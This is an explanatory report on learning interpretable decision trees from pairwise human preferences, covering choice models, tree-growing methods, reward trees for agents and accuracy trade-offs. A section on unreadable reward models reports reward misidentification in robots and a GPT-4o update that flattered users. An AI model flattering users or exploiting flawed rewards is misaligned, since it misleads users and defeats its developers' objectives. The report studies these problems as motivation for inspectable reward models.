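# Interpretable decision trees for learning human preferences: how they work, what they cost in accuracy, and what reading them reveals

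## What is a preference tree, and why use one?

A preference tree is a small set of nested yes-or-no tests that predicts which of two options a person will prefer, or how good a single option is. A program builds the tree from choices people have already made. Researchers use these trees when someone has to read and check what a system has learned about human preferences. For example, a pilot might review the goals of an automatic flight controller, or a clinician might want to know why one patient's message went to the top of the inbox.

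Suppose a tenant has looked at forty flats and compared them two at a time, and a program has turned those choices into this tree:

- Is the rent above £1,200 a month?
  - Yes: is the journey to work under 15 minutes?
    - Yes: score 0.5 (6 flats)
    - No: score −2.0 (13 flats)
  - No: is the journey to work over 45 minutes?
    - Yes: score −0.5 (7 flats)
    - No: score 1.5 (14 flats)

The tree can now score two new flats. The first costs £1,100 and is 30 minutes from work. It scores 1.5 because its rent is at most £1,200 and its journey is at most 45 minutes. The second costs £1,400 and is 10 minutes from work, so it scores 0.5. The tree therefore predicts that the tenant will take the cheaper flat.

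A feature is a measured property that a tree can test, and the features here are rent and journey time. Each test is called a split, and each end point, where the tree gives its score, is called a leaf. A tree's depth is the largest number of splits between the top and a leaf. A tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves, so this tree, with depth 2, has the maximum of four. Leaf size is the number of training cases in a leaf. The leaf for expensive flats close to work has only six, so its score is based on less evidence than the other leaves' scores.

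A tree that scores one option at a time, like this one, is a utility tree. A comparison tree takes both options at once, often as differences between their features ("is the first flat at least £200 cheaper?"), and directly predicts which one the person will prefer. A reader can see from it when one flat is preferred to another, but can't easily see which flat is best overall.

### Why choices and not ratings

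The tenant could have rated every flat out of ten. Most work on preference learning avoids such ratings because people find them hard to give. *DT-PBO* (2025), which describes a method for learning trees from comparisons, uses the example of cake. Explaining why a slice deserves a 7 rather than an 8 is much harder than saying that one prefers chocolate cake to carrot cake. Each person also has their own rating scale, which can shift from day to day.

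Asking people to compare two items can give more accurate results than asking them to rate each one, even though two ratings can be converted into a comparison and not the other way around. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this on seven tasks with 100 people each. Some participants gave a number for each item and others picked the larger of two. Comparisons derived from the numbers had a higher error rate than direct comparisons on every task. The error was 46% against 17% for distances between cities, but only 31% against 29% for advertising taglines. People evidently do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. Comparing was also faster on all seven tasks.

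Five of those tasks had right answers, unlike questions of taste. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer test, in which 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings both by comparing them and by rating them. On a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, the experts' rankings scored 0.795 from comparisons and 0.697 from ratings. The experts made many more comparisons than ratings, but comparisons still produced higher agreement when the researchers equalised the numbers.

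Comparisons also have drawbacks. They show which painting is better, but not whether either is good. The number of possible pairs also grows with the square of the number of items, so 50 paintings make 1,225 pairs. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) therefore suggest starting with simple thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and saving comparisons for the strongest items, since an early comparison may be wasted on the two worst. And the advantage of comparisons may not carry over to language models acting as judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), adding an irrelevant, distracting feature flipped 35% of these judges' pairwise preferences but only 9% of their absolute scores.

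### From scores to probabilities

People do not always make the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, and they chose the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had at first found one answer only slightly better, they chose it again 58.6% of the time. The sample is small, but it shows why models of choice predict a probability rather than a certain winner.

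The usual way to get that probability is the Bradley-Terry model. If option A has score a and option B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

For the two flats above, the difference is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Against a flat with a score of −2.0, the cheaper flat would win about 97% of the time. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every leaf would leave them unchanged. Pairwise choices therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reader can interpret a leaf's score of 1.5 only by comparing it with the scores of other leaves.

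Thurstone's older model assumes that the worth of each option fluctuates according to a normal distribution, whereas Bradley-Terry uses the logistic distribution. In practice, the two models usually give similar results.

### Why an unreadable objective is a problem

Scores like these can also be used to train AI systems. A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour or answers and serves as the training objective. To train a chatbot this way, developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, fit a reward model to them, then adjust the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers. The reward model is normally a neural network. Its last step may be a simple weighted sum, but the sum is over thousands of unnamed numbers (4,096 in the language model LLaMA 7B), so nobody can tell by reading it what earns a high score.

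This matters because a wrong reward model can pass the ordinary tests. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted reward models to more than 52,000 artificial comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. In one task, a robot feeds a person with a spoon. The reward model identified the better of two unseen attempts 97.6% of the time, but the robot trained on it succeeded in only 60% of attempts, against 99% for a robot trained on the true objective. Because the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most of the training data, the reward model gave higher rewards for a lower signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth. That difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards and even behind the person's head. In another task, reaching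 for a target, test accuracy was 96.6% but the success rate was 10%.

This is called causal confusion, which means learning to reward something that merely accompanied good behaviour in the data. In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing robot than for the successful one, so the objective was wrong even though the training had worked.

Commercial systems have had related problems. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their anger and doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline tests had generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update had liked it. The company believes that several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI's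 *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes another case. After users complained about an overfamiliar tone, staff found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. They traced the increase to a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, which tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

Developers can test a reward model directly for bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them close to the state of the art, and found that accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer opened with an expression of doubt. But someone has to suspect a bias before they can test for it, and developers are unlikely to suspect one as odd as a bias involving goblins.

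### What a tree offers

A reward tree is a reward model in the form of a decision tree. The hope is that a reader can find faults in the model by looking at the tree. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) present trees as a middle way between weighted sums, which are easy to read but can express very little, and neural networks, which are flexible but hard to interpret.

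In the example of the flats, lengthening the journey from 10 to 20 minutes lowers an expensive flat's score by 2.5 points but doesn't change a cheap flat's score. A weighted sum of rent and journey time subtracts the same amount for those ten minutes whatever the rent, unless somebody adds a special term by hand. A tree can represent such thresholds and exceptions directly.

Bewley and colleagues give a more serious example, in which a simulated aircraft has to follow another jet. They generated artificial choices, called oracle preferences, from a known scoring rule, which let them check the tree against that rule. The rule penalized flying below an altitude of 50, and the resulting tree, with 17 leaves, contained exactly that test. An aircraft trained on the tree broke the limit in eight of 500 flights. An earlier flight, made while the tree was still being learned, also broke the limit.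 The researchers could follow its scores by hand from step to step and see the reward rise as the aircraft closed the distance, then collapse as it dropped below 50.

They could also trace that leaf's low score to 30 moments from four training flights. In 49 recorded choices, a flight that had entered the leaf was compared with one that had passed through the neighbouring leaf above the limit, and the flight that stayed above was preferred every time. Someone who doubts a score can go back to the particular choices behind it, which is very hard to do with a neural network.

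The remaining reason, that people can check a tree before anyone trains an agent on it, has weaker support. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) learned a tree from human choices about a simulated car that had to reach a goal. The tree penalised the car for leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead, and in places rewarded it for facing away from the goal. Both faults are plain from the tree's tests. In the training data the car always started out facing right, and in most of the successful runs the goal was in front of it. But Bewley and Lecue read the tree after the car had failed, when they already knew that something was wrong. The case is therefore good evidence that the faults were visible in the tree, but it doesn't show whether a reader would have caught them beforehand.

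### The worry about crudeness

A tree with four leaves can give only four different scores. The tenant's tree gives 1.5 to a flat that costs £600 and is ten minutes from work, and the same score to one that costs £1,190 and is 44 minutes away. It therefore predicts a 50% chance of the tenant choosing either flat, even though the first is much cheaper and closer. More splits would separate the two, but they would also make the tree longer to read, and a tree small enough to read may be too crude to predict choices accurately.

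The aircraft tree has a gap of this sort. The true rule set an ideal distance of 20 from the other jet, but the lowest distance in any of the tree's tests was 43.3. Bewley and colleagues suspect this happened because the data held too few choices between flights at close range, not because of the tree's size. Bewley and Lecue found a similar gap in a tree for a simulated moon lander. The tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the lander crashed. When they spread the same number of human judgements over a longer training period, the new tree included a speed limit and the landings became softer.

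Trees are inherently somewhat crude because they approximate a smooth slope with a series of steps. *DT-PBO* compared trees with Gaussian processes, a flexible statistical method that suits smooth curves, at finding the best option on eight artificial preference functions. The trees did worse on two smooth functions and better on three that were more jagged. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on the shape of the preferences, and researchers disagree about how large it usually is.

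### Readable by construction, or explained afterwards

A reward tree is readable because the tests it shows are the ones that produce the score. But it is only as understandable as its features. One of the trees in *DT-PBO* ranks patients' messages by urgency, using features such as chest pain and respiratory distress that a language model extracted from the messages. A clinician can check how the tree uses "respiratory distress" but not how the language model identified it in a message.

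The alternative is to keep the unreadable model and fit an explanation to it afterwards. *RewardExplainer* (2026), for example, used 50 pairs of answers scored by a neural reward model to identify six suspected biases, including biases toward padding and prestigious-sounding language. Further training against such biases improved the results of three reward models on two tests of bias. Such explanations can therefore be useful, but they are only approximations and may leave out or misstate what the model does.

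A decision tree can be fitted to people's choices, in which case it is the preference model, or to another model's outputs, in which case it is an explanation of that model. The explanation's fidelity is the share of cases in which the tree agrees with the model. A tree with 90% fidelity misdescribes one in ten of the model's judgements, and it doesn't show which ones.

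## How is a tree learned from pairwise choices?

Ordinary tree learning needs a label for every item, such as a price for each house or a diagnosis for each patient. Pairwise choices don't provide these labels, since the tenant in the earlier example only picked the better of two flats and never gave any flat a number. Methods for learning preference trees differ mainly in how they handle the missing labels.

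### How an ordinary tree grows

The standard method is CART, short for classification and regression trees, which Leo Breiman and three co-authors published in 1984. Suppose for a moment that the tenant had rated six flats out of ten:

| Monthly rent | £800 | £950 | £1,100 | £1,300 | £1,500 | £1,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 8 | 7 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The average rating is 6. CART measures how mixed the group is by squaring each rating's distance from the average and adding up the squares, which gives 28. It then tries every split. For rent, the candidates are the midpoints between neighbouring values. A split at £1,200 produces two groups with average ratings of 8 and 4, and the squared distances from those averages add up to 4. A split at £1,025 would leave a total of 21.25. CART does the same for journey time and every other feature, keeps the split with the lowest total,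 and repeats the process in each new group. It stops when the groups become too small or another split would reduce the total too little. Each leaf predicts the average rating of the flats in it.

This procedure is greedy, meaning that it chooses the best split at each step without considering later splits. Trying every possible tree would take far too long, because the number of trees grows very quickly with their size. But a greedy procedure can miss useful splits. Suppose a tenant likes furnished flats on short leases and unfurnished flats on long ones, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither furnishing nor lease length separates good flats from bad ones on its own, so a greedy program has no reason to split on either, although splitting on both would separate them perfectly.

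Every step of CART uses the ratings. Without them, the program can't compute an average or the distances from it, so it can't tell a good split from a bad one.

### Three ways to present a pair

One solution is to treat each pair as a single item. Each row of data then holds the first flat's rent and journey time, the second flat's rent and journey time, and a label for whether the first flat won. Any standard tree program can learn a comparison tree from such rows, but the tree will treat the two positions differently. For example, a tree with one split might predict that the first flat wins if its rent is below £1,200 and loses otherwise. Given two flats at £900 and £1,000, the tree predicts that whichever is listed first wins.

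A common fix is to enter every comparison twice, once in each order, with the label reversed. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) does this to avoid learning order effects, although its model is a weighted sum, not a tree. The fix only partly works for trees. In the doubled data, a split on the first flat's rent and a split on the second flat's rent look equally good. The program picks one of them, and the one-split tree still contradicts itself. A larger tree has to learn each rule a second time in mirror image, which *DT-PBO* criticises as highly inefficient. Even a simple rule like "the first flat is cheaper" takes many splits, because each split can only compare one flat's rent with a fixed number.

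The program can instead subtract the second flat's features from the first's and learn from the differences. A single split then captures "the first flat is cheaper", but this discards the absolute levels, so a £200 saving looks the same between flats at £600 and £800 as between flats at £2,600 and £2,800. In *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026) object that this assumes a constant trade-off. The same saving has to make up for the same number of extra minutes on the train however expensive the flats are, whereas people's real trade-offs tend to vary with the absolute levels.

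A utility tree avoids both problems. Its splits refer to actual rents, and because it scores each flat separately, swapping the two flats reverses the prediction. But it is harder to learn, because people gave only choices and the program has to infer the scores from them.

These trees all sort options, but when many people have judged the same few options, a tree can sort the people instead. Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis (2011), in *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning*, used 192 people's judgements of the six finalists in a German television modelling contest. Each person saw all 15 pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive woman in each. The researchers fitted one Bradley-Terry model to everybody, then checked whether the finalists' scores shifted systematically with the judges' age, gender or familiarity with the show.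 Age gave the clearest shift, so the first split separated people over 52 from the rest. Further splits on whether the younger judges had watched the season regularly, and then on gender, produced four groups, each with its own ranking of the finalists. Liu and Shih (2016), in *Score-Scale Decision Tree for Paired Comparison Data*, build a similar kind of tree by turning each person's comparisons into a total score for every option, then growing an ordinary regression tree on those totals.

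Such trees are useful for finding out who prefers what, but they don't show which properties of an option make people prefer it, so they can't score an option that nobody has judged.

### Choices that go in a circle

Comparison trees and utility trees also differ in what they can represent. Suppose a shopper compares three products two at a time, choosing the higher-quality one if their quality differs by more than 1 point and the cheaper one otherwise.

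| Product | Quality | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

A and B differ by only 1 point of quality, so the shopper takes B, which is cheaper. B and C also differ by 1 point, so C beats B. But A and C differ by 2 points, so A beats C. The choices form a cycle, so no product is best.

A comparison tree built on differences can reproduce this rule exactly with three splits:

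- Is the first product's quality more than 1 point higher?
  - Yes: the first product wins
  - No: is its quality more than 1 point lower?
    - Yes: the second product wins
    - No: is the first product cheaper?
      - Yes: the first product wins
      - No: the second product wins

No utility tree can do the same, whatever its size. If B beats A and C beats B, then C must have a higher score than A and so has to beat it. When the three choices occur equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are equal, because every product wins once and loses once. The model then predicts 50% for each pair, although the shopper is completely predictable. This is an extreme case of a general result in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). When people's choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, fitting it anyway yields the Bradley-Terry model closest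 to their actual choice probabilities, as measured by the KL divergence, but even that model may still be far from them.

The example is a variation on one in Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), where an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. When two candidates' IQ scores differ by 3 points or less, the employer therefore hires the more experienced one. Tversky observed that cycles are impossible in any model that gives each option its own value. He also studied models that compare two options feature by feature, weigh each difference and add up the results. With three or more features, such a model avoids cycles only if every difference counts in strict proportion to its size, which makes it equivalent to scoring each option separately. A rule that ignores small gaps breaks this condition, so some of the possible options must form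 a cycle.

Tversky then tried to produce cycles in real people. He made five gambles that ranged from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability easy to overlook. Eight students compared every pair 20 times over five weeks. One student picked the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 gamble only 15% of the time. For five of the eight, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that their underlying preferences were free of cycles. When Tversky explained cycles to the participants, they were almost certain that their own choices had been consistent.

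He had selected these eight from 18 students because they seemed to choose this way in a trial session, and had designed the gambles to provoke such choices. The results are therefore weak evidence of how common cycles are. Ranyard and Taylor, in *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, report that early replications supported Tversky but later research cast doubt on the evidence from the gambling task. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) re-examines his data along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argues that unambiguous evidence of individuals with cyclic preferences is lacking.

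If cycles are as rare as that suggests, a utility tree loses little by excluding them. A comparison tree may even contain cycles that were absent from the person's own choices, because of where the program put its thresholds. Cycles can also make it impossible to tell someone which flat is best, since every flat may lose to another.

### Splitting on winners and losers

*DT-PBO* gives a way to grow a utility tree directly from pairs. The idea is that a good split puts winners on one side and losers on the other, whatever their scores turn out to be. For a candidate split, each pair counts as +1 if the winner lies above the threshold and the loser below it, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 if both lie on the same side. The consistency score is the average of these values, ignoring the sign:

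consistency score = |sum of the pairs' values| / number of pairs

Suppose the tenant has made 10 choices and the program is considering a split at a rent of £1,200. In 7 pairs the winner costs less than £1,200 and the loser costs more. In 1 pair the reverse is true, and in 2 pairs both flats are on the same side. The score is |−7 + 1 + 0| / 10 = 0.6. A split that put every winner on one side and every loser on the other would score 1, and a split unrelated to the choices would score about 0.

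The program calculates this score for every midpoint of every numerical feature and keeps the one with the highest score, much as CART does with its squared distances. Before looking for deeper splits, it sets aside all the pairs that the new split has separated, a step CART doesn't need. In the example, this removes 8 pairs and leaves 2. If one of the remaining pairs is on the cheap side and the other is on the expensive side, the program has only one choice to learn from in each branch.

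The program discards choices between a cheap flat and an expensive one because, on the cheap side, it now has to learn what makes one cheap flat better than another, and those choices don't directly show this. *DT-PBO* proves that such pairs carry no information about the deeper splits if the gap created by the first split is larger than all the remaining differences between flats on opposite sides, but this condition often fails. In the tenant's original tree, an expensive flat close to work scores 0.5 and a cheap flat far from work scores −0.5. If the tenant picks the expensive one, that is evidence that a long journey makes a cheap flat less appealing, but the program ignores it when choosing splits on the cheap side.

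The researchers tried keeping these pairs by passing each one down to the branch that contained its winner. To prevent repeated splits on the same feature, they didn't let a pair influence later splits on any feature that had already separated it. On the dataset they used, average accuracy on new choices was 60% when they kept the pairs and 63% when they dropped them. Results varied by around 30 percentage points either way, so the difference means little. The tree was much harder to read when they kept the pairs, even with its depth limited to 4. Dropping them makes the data run out quickly, so the trees tend to stay small without a separate size limit.

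Quadt and colleagues use an example with three choices to show how the splits build on each other. Three options have the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 on some measure. The person prefers 0.4 to both of the others, and 0.2 to 0.8. A split at 0.3 separates two of the pairs, but the preferred option is above the threshold in one and below it in the other, so they cancel and the score is 0. A split at 0.6 also separates two pairs, and the preferred option is below it in both, so it scores 2/3 and becomes the first split. That leaves only the choice between 0.2 and 0.4, which a split at 0.3 now separates perfectly. The finished tree gives its highest score to options between 0.3 and 0.6, so the method can find a preference for the middle of a range even though each split only divides high from low.

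With few choices, the split with the best score may have scored well by chance. *DT-PBO* gives a bound on this risk. For N independent pairs, the chance that a given split's score is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−Nε²/2). Multiplying this by the number of candidate splits bounds the chance that any of their scores is off by that much. With 200 pairs and 50 candidates, the chance that any score is off by 0.3 or more is at most about 1.2%. With 10 pairs and one candidate, the formula gives more than 100% for the same error, so it guarantees nothing. Deeper splits have the same problem because the program chooses them from the few remaining pairs. The bound also assumes that the pairs are independent, which they aren't when the program picks each question based on earlier answers. *DT-PBO* presents the result as a motivation for the score, not as proof that the program chooses the right split.

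### Scoring the leaves and choosing the next question

Once the splits are in place, the program calculates a score for each leaf. It uses all the pairs it had set aside, because they show how the leaves compare with each other. Pairs whose two options fall in the same leaf no longer affect the result, since the tree gives each option a 50% chance of being chosen whatever the scores are.

*DT-PBO* uses a version of Thurstone's model. If two leaves have scores a and b, then

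P(A preferred to B) = Φ((a − b) / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the amount of noise in the person's choices. The method also starts from a prior assumption that each leaf's score comes from a normal distribution centred on zero. The program looks for the scores that best balance the prior against the observed choices.

In the example of the 10 choices, suppose the tree stops after the split on rent. The cheap leaf was chosen over the expensive leaf in 7 of 8 comparisons, so its estimated chance of winning would be 87.5% from the choices alone. The prior pulls this estimate towards 50%, and how strongly it does so depends only on the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance. Quadt and colleagues set the ratio to a quarter, which gives about 86%, while a ratio of 1 would give about 81%. The prior matters most when the record is one-sided. If the cheap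 leaf had won all 8 comparisons, the gap between the two scores would be infinite without a prior, but a prior with a ratio of a quarter keeps the prediction at about 97%.

The program also estimates how uncertain each score is. It uses a Laplace approximation, which is a normal distribution whose width depends on how quickly the fit gets worse as the scores move away from their best values. A leaf with few comparisons gets a wide distribution. Because choices can't determine the absolute level of the scores, the method makes the scores add up to zero.

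This uncertainty covers the scores, not the splits. The program treats the tree as given, so a narrow distribution for the cheap leaf doesn't indicate whether £1,150 was the right threshold or whether the first question should have been about rent.

*DT-PBO* uses these estimates to choose the next question. Its rule, called qEUBO, calculates for each pair of leaves the expected score of whichever turns out to be better. Suppose the leading leaf scores 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. One rival scores 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another scores 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.0. If the scores are independent, the expected score of the better leaf is 1.50 with the first rival and 1.59 with the second. The program therefore compares the leading leaf with the second rival, which has a lower average but might be better than the leader. It picks one option at random from each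 of the two leaves, shows them to the person, adds the answer to the data and grows a new tree.

qEUBO can't choose between two options in the same leaf, because the tree scores them equally. Yet those are the comparisons that the program needs in order to split the leaf further. In its experiments with a fixed list of items, *DT-PBO* handles this with a simple rule that allows such questions only within the leaf that currently looks best. Quadt and colleagues add a term to the formula that rewards a question if its answer is likely to change the consistency score inside the leaf.

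Both methods try to find the person's favourite option in as few questions as possible. They focus their questions on the most promising leaves, so the finished tree is likely to describe good options in more detail than bad ones.

### When people compare whole sequences

To train an agent, people watch two clips of a robot or an aircraft and say which went better, but a reward model has to score each moment within the clips. A single choice may cover hundreds of moments and doesn't show which ones led the person to choose as they did.

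Bewley and Lecue divide the learning into stages, which Bewley and colleagues later refined, because a tree is hard to fit all at once. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A small change in a tree's threshold usually sends every case down the same branch as before, so the error stays the same and gradient descent has no direction to follow. Soft trees, which a later section covers, avoid this problem.

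The first stage estimates a total score for each sequence from the pairwise choices, without scoring individual moments. Bewley and Lecue used Thurstone's model because, when they tried Bradley-Terry, a few sequences got enormous scores and one mistaken choice could reorder the whole ranking. Bewley and colleagues later used Bradley-Terry, with the scores rescaled to a fixed spread, and found that it made little difference. With either model, a chain of comparisons has to link every sequence to every other. If a person splits the flights into two sets and compares them only within each set, the choices can't show how the two sets compare.

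The next stage spreads each total evenly over the sequence's time steps. Suppose one 10-step sequence has a total of 10 and another has a total of 2. Each step of the first is then worth 1, and each step of the second is worth 0.2. A leaf's reward is the average worth of the steps in it. If a leaf contains 8 steps from the first sequence and 2 from the second, its reward is

(8 × 1 + 2 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.84

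The leaf with the remaining steps, 2 from the first sequence and 8 from the second, has a reward of (2 × 1 + 8 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.36. Leaves therefore have high rewards when many of their steps come from good sequences.

Averaging also shrinks the gap between the sequences. Adding up the leaf rewards gives 8 × 0.84 + 2 × 0.36 = 7.44 for the first sequence and 4.56 for the second. The order is right, but the gap is 2.88 instead of 8. Leaf rewards of about 1.27 and −0.07 would reproduce the original totals. Bewley and Lecue tried fitting rewards that way, by least squares, but gave it up because a leaf that only one very good sequence had visited, perhaps for a single step, could end up with an extreme reward. The method was also slow, since the program had to solve the whole problem again for every candidate split.

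Even spreading can also produce misleading rewards in small leaves. In the aircraft tree described earlier, one leaf contained a single moment from the eighth-best of the 200 flights in the data. The leaf got a high reward although the aircraft was far from its target at that moment.

Credit is spread evenly because nobody knows in advance which steps caused the preference, so treating them alike is the weakest assumption. However, this also gives credit to steps that had no effect on the preference. Bewley and Lecue collected choices from 62 people about a simulated maze with lava to avoid and food to reach. Most of the sequences that got to the top third of the maze went on to the food, so every step in the top third shared the credit, and the learned tree gave a large reward to the whole area. An agent trained on this tree solved most of the maze but then had no incentive to go the rest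 of the way.

The method also makes the doubtful assumption that people judge each moment of a clip separately and add up the results. Bewley and Lecue note that people tend to remember the most intense moments and the end of an experience better than the rest, and that they may judge a clip by what they expect to happen next or by what nearly happened. The researchers played the clips side by side on a loop with no time limit, hoping to reduce the memory effect. They defend the assumption as simple and mathematically convenient, but say that finding a more realistic one is important future work.

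### Splitting on variance or on mistakes

Once every time step has a number attached, those numbers can serve as the missing labels, so Bewley and Lecue can use CART almost unchanged. The program looks for the split that makes the steps in each leaf as similar as possible in worth. It grows the tree to a set size, then prunes splits that do little to improve its predictions.

This is fast, because a new split affects only the leaf it divides. But the numbers are intermediate estimates, and the goal is to predict choices, not to match the estimates closely. Suppose the tree already ranks the best flights above all the others. A further split that raises their predicted totals from 7 to 9 may bring them closer to the estimates, but it changes no predicted choice. Another split might barely affect the variance but reverse the order of two middling flights, correcting every choice between them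 that the tree had predicted wrongly.

Bewley and colleagues therefore tried a more direct rule. For each candidate split, the program recalculates the total reward of the sequences, predicts all the recorded choices again and counts the mistakes. It keeps the split that removes the most mistakes. They compared the two rules on three simulated flying tasks, using 1,000 artificial choices and ten repeats for each. The table shows median scores, where 0 means aircraft trained on the tree flew as well as those with access to the true scoring rule, and 1 means they did no better than flying at random.

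| Task | Splitting on variance | Splitting on mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Joining another jet in formation | 0.284 | 0.120 |
| Chasing a jet as it turns | 0.126 | 0.040 |
| Landing | 0.062 | 0.050 |

Splitting on mistakes worked better each time, though only slightly for landing. Its trees also grew more slowly early on, when there were few choices to learn from, which suggests they were less prone to fitting noise. The aircraft tree described earlier came from splitting on mistakes. The best tree grown by splitting on variance for the same task didn't learn the altitude limit precisely.

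The direct rule stops as soon as no single split would correct a mistake, even if two splits together would correct several. The researchers also tried a rule that considered how confident each prediction was, as well as whether it was right. That rule needed far more computing and was more likely to overfit, or learn chance patterns in the data that don't carry over to new cases.

Both teams update the tree while the agent is still learning, so that people can judge its latest behaviour. Bewley and Lecue ask more often about sequences whose scores are high or uncertain. If the tree has overrated a kind of behaviour, the person is likely to see it soon and vote against it. Each of their experiments used about 600 choices, or roughly an hour of a person's time. Bewley and colleagues instead compare each new sequence with randomly chosen earlier ones.

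In the original method, each update started from the existing tree. Bewley and colleagues found that this preserved poor splits made when there were only a few choices to learn from, so they now grow the tree from scratch at each update. Its structure still tends to stabilize as choices accumulate, because each new batch is a smaller share of the data.

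## How do depth, pruning and leaf size affect accuracy?

A program could keep splitting a tree until every leaf held a single case. More splits let the tree describe preferences in finer detail, but each prediction then rests on fewer cases. Developers manage this trade-off by limiting the depth, setting a minimum leaf size, or pruning the tree after it has grown large.

### Depth

Suppose a tenant scores every flat from 0 to 1 for light (x) and quiet (y), and accepts a flat when x + y is more than 1. If all combinations of scores are equally common, the flats fill a square, and a diagonal separates the accepted flats from the rejected ones. Since each split tests only one feature, a tree has to approximate this diagonal with steps.

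With one split, such as "is x above 0.5?", the tree gets 75% of flats right. Its errors fall in two triangles, each covering an eighth of the square. A second level of splits can give each half its own threshold for y, 0.75 on the left and 0.25 on the right. The errors then fall in four smaller triangles, which together cover 12.5% of the square.

More generally, the tree can cut x into k equal strips and give each strip one threshold for y. Each strip then has two triangles of errors, with sides of length 1/(2k), so the total error is

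k × 2 × ½ × (1/(2k))² = 1/(4k)

| Depth | Strips | Leaves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 75% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 93.75% |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 96.9% |
| 5 | 16 | 32 | 98.4% |
| 6 | 32 | 64 | 99.2% |

Each added level halves the error and doubles the number of leaves. Going from depth 1 to depth 2 adds two leaves and raises accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, while going from depth 5 to depth 6 adds 32 leaves and raises it by less than one point.

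The example was chosen to be hard for trees. A weighted sum of x and y would classify every flat correctly. If the tenant rejected every flat above £1,200, a single split would do the same, and extra depth would add nothing. Sloping boundaries get harder for trees as the number of features grows. Rosenbrock, one of the artificial preference functions in *DT-PBO*, has its best options along a thin curved ridge, which a tree can only cover with many small rectangles. On this function and one other, the trees did worse than Gaussian processes with more than about seven or eight features.

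*DT-PBO* also measured the effect of depth directly, on eight functions with two to six features. For each depth limit, the program asked 200 questions and recommended an option, and the researchers recorded how far that option fell short of the true best. On seven functions, a limit of 4 to 6 was enough for the best results. On the eighth, trees deeper than 6 did slightly better.

This is encouraging, but the experiment tested whether the program could find a favourite. A tree can do that with very little information about the worse options, so the result doesn't show that a depth of 4 to 6 is enough to predict choices between any two options.

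### Leaf size

A leaf's prediction is an average, and an average of a few cases is unreliable. Suppose a person accepts 70% of the flats of a certain kind. If an acceptance counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, a single answer has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The average of n independent answers has a variance n times smaller, and its standard error is the square root of that:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

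If the true rate in a leaf is 70%, the standard error with 10 cases is about 14 percentage points, so an observed rate of 56% or 84% would not be unusual. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases, and with 100 cases it is about 5 points.

A large tree has many small leaves, and some of them will be misleading by chance. Suppose a tenant accepts or rejects flats by tossing a coin, and a tree sorts the decisions into 32 leaves of ten cases each. Each leaf has about an 11% chance of containing at least eight matching answers, so on average three or four leaves will look like strong preferences.

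A minimum leaf size guards against this, but it can also hide real exceptions. In the first example in this report, 19 of the tenant's 40 flats were expensive. Six of these were close to work and scored 0.5, and the other 13 scored −2.0. With a minimum leaf size of 10, the program can't split the 19 flats, because one side would always have fewer than 10. If it gave them all their average score, about −1.2, the tree would predict that the tenant prefers a cheap flat far from work, which scores −0.5, to an expensive one close by. The original tree predicts the opposite. Six flats are too few to tell whether the minimum has removed a real exception for short journeys or prevented a mistake based on chance.

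Pairwise choices make the problem worse, because they thin out faster than labelled cases as a tree gets deeper. An even split of 200 labelled flats sends 100 down each branch. But in *DT-PBO*'s method, a choice helps with deeper splits only if both of its flats go down the same branch. If the pairs are random, the first split separates half of them and leaves each branch with a quarter of the total.

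| Levels of splits | Labelled flats per branch | Choices per branch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 |
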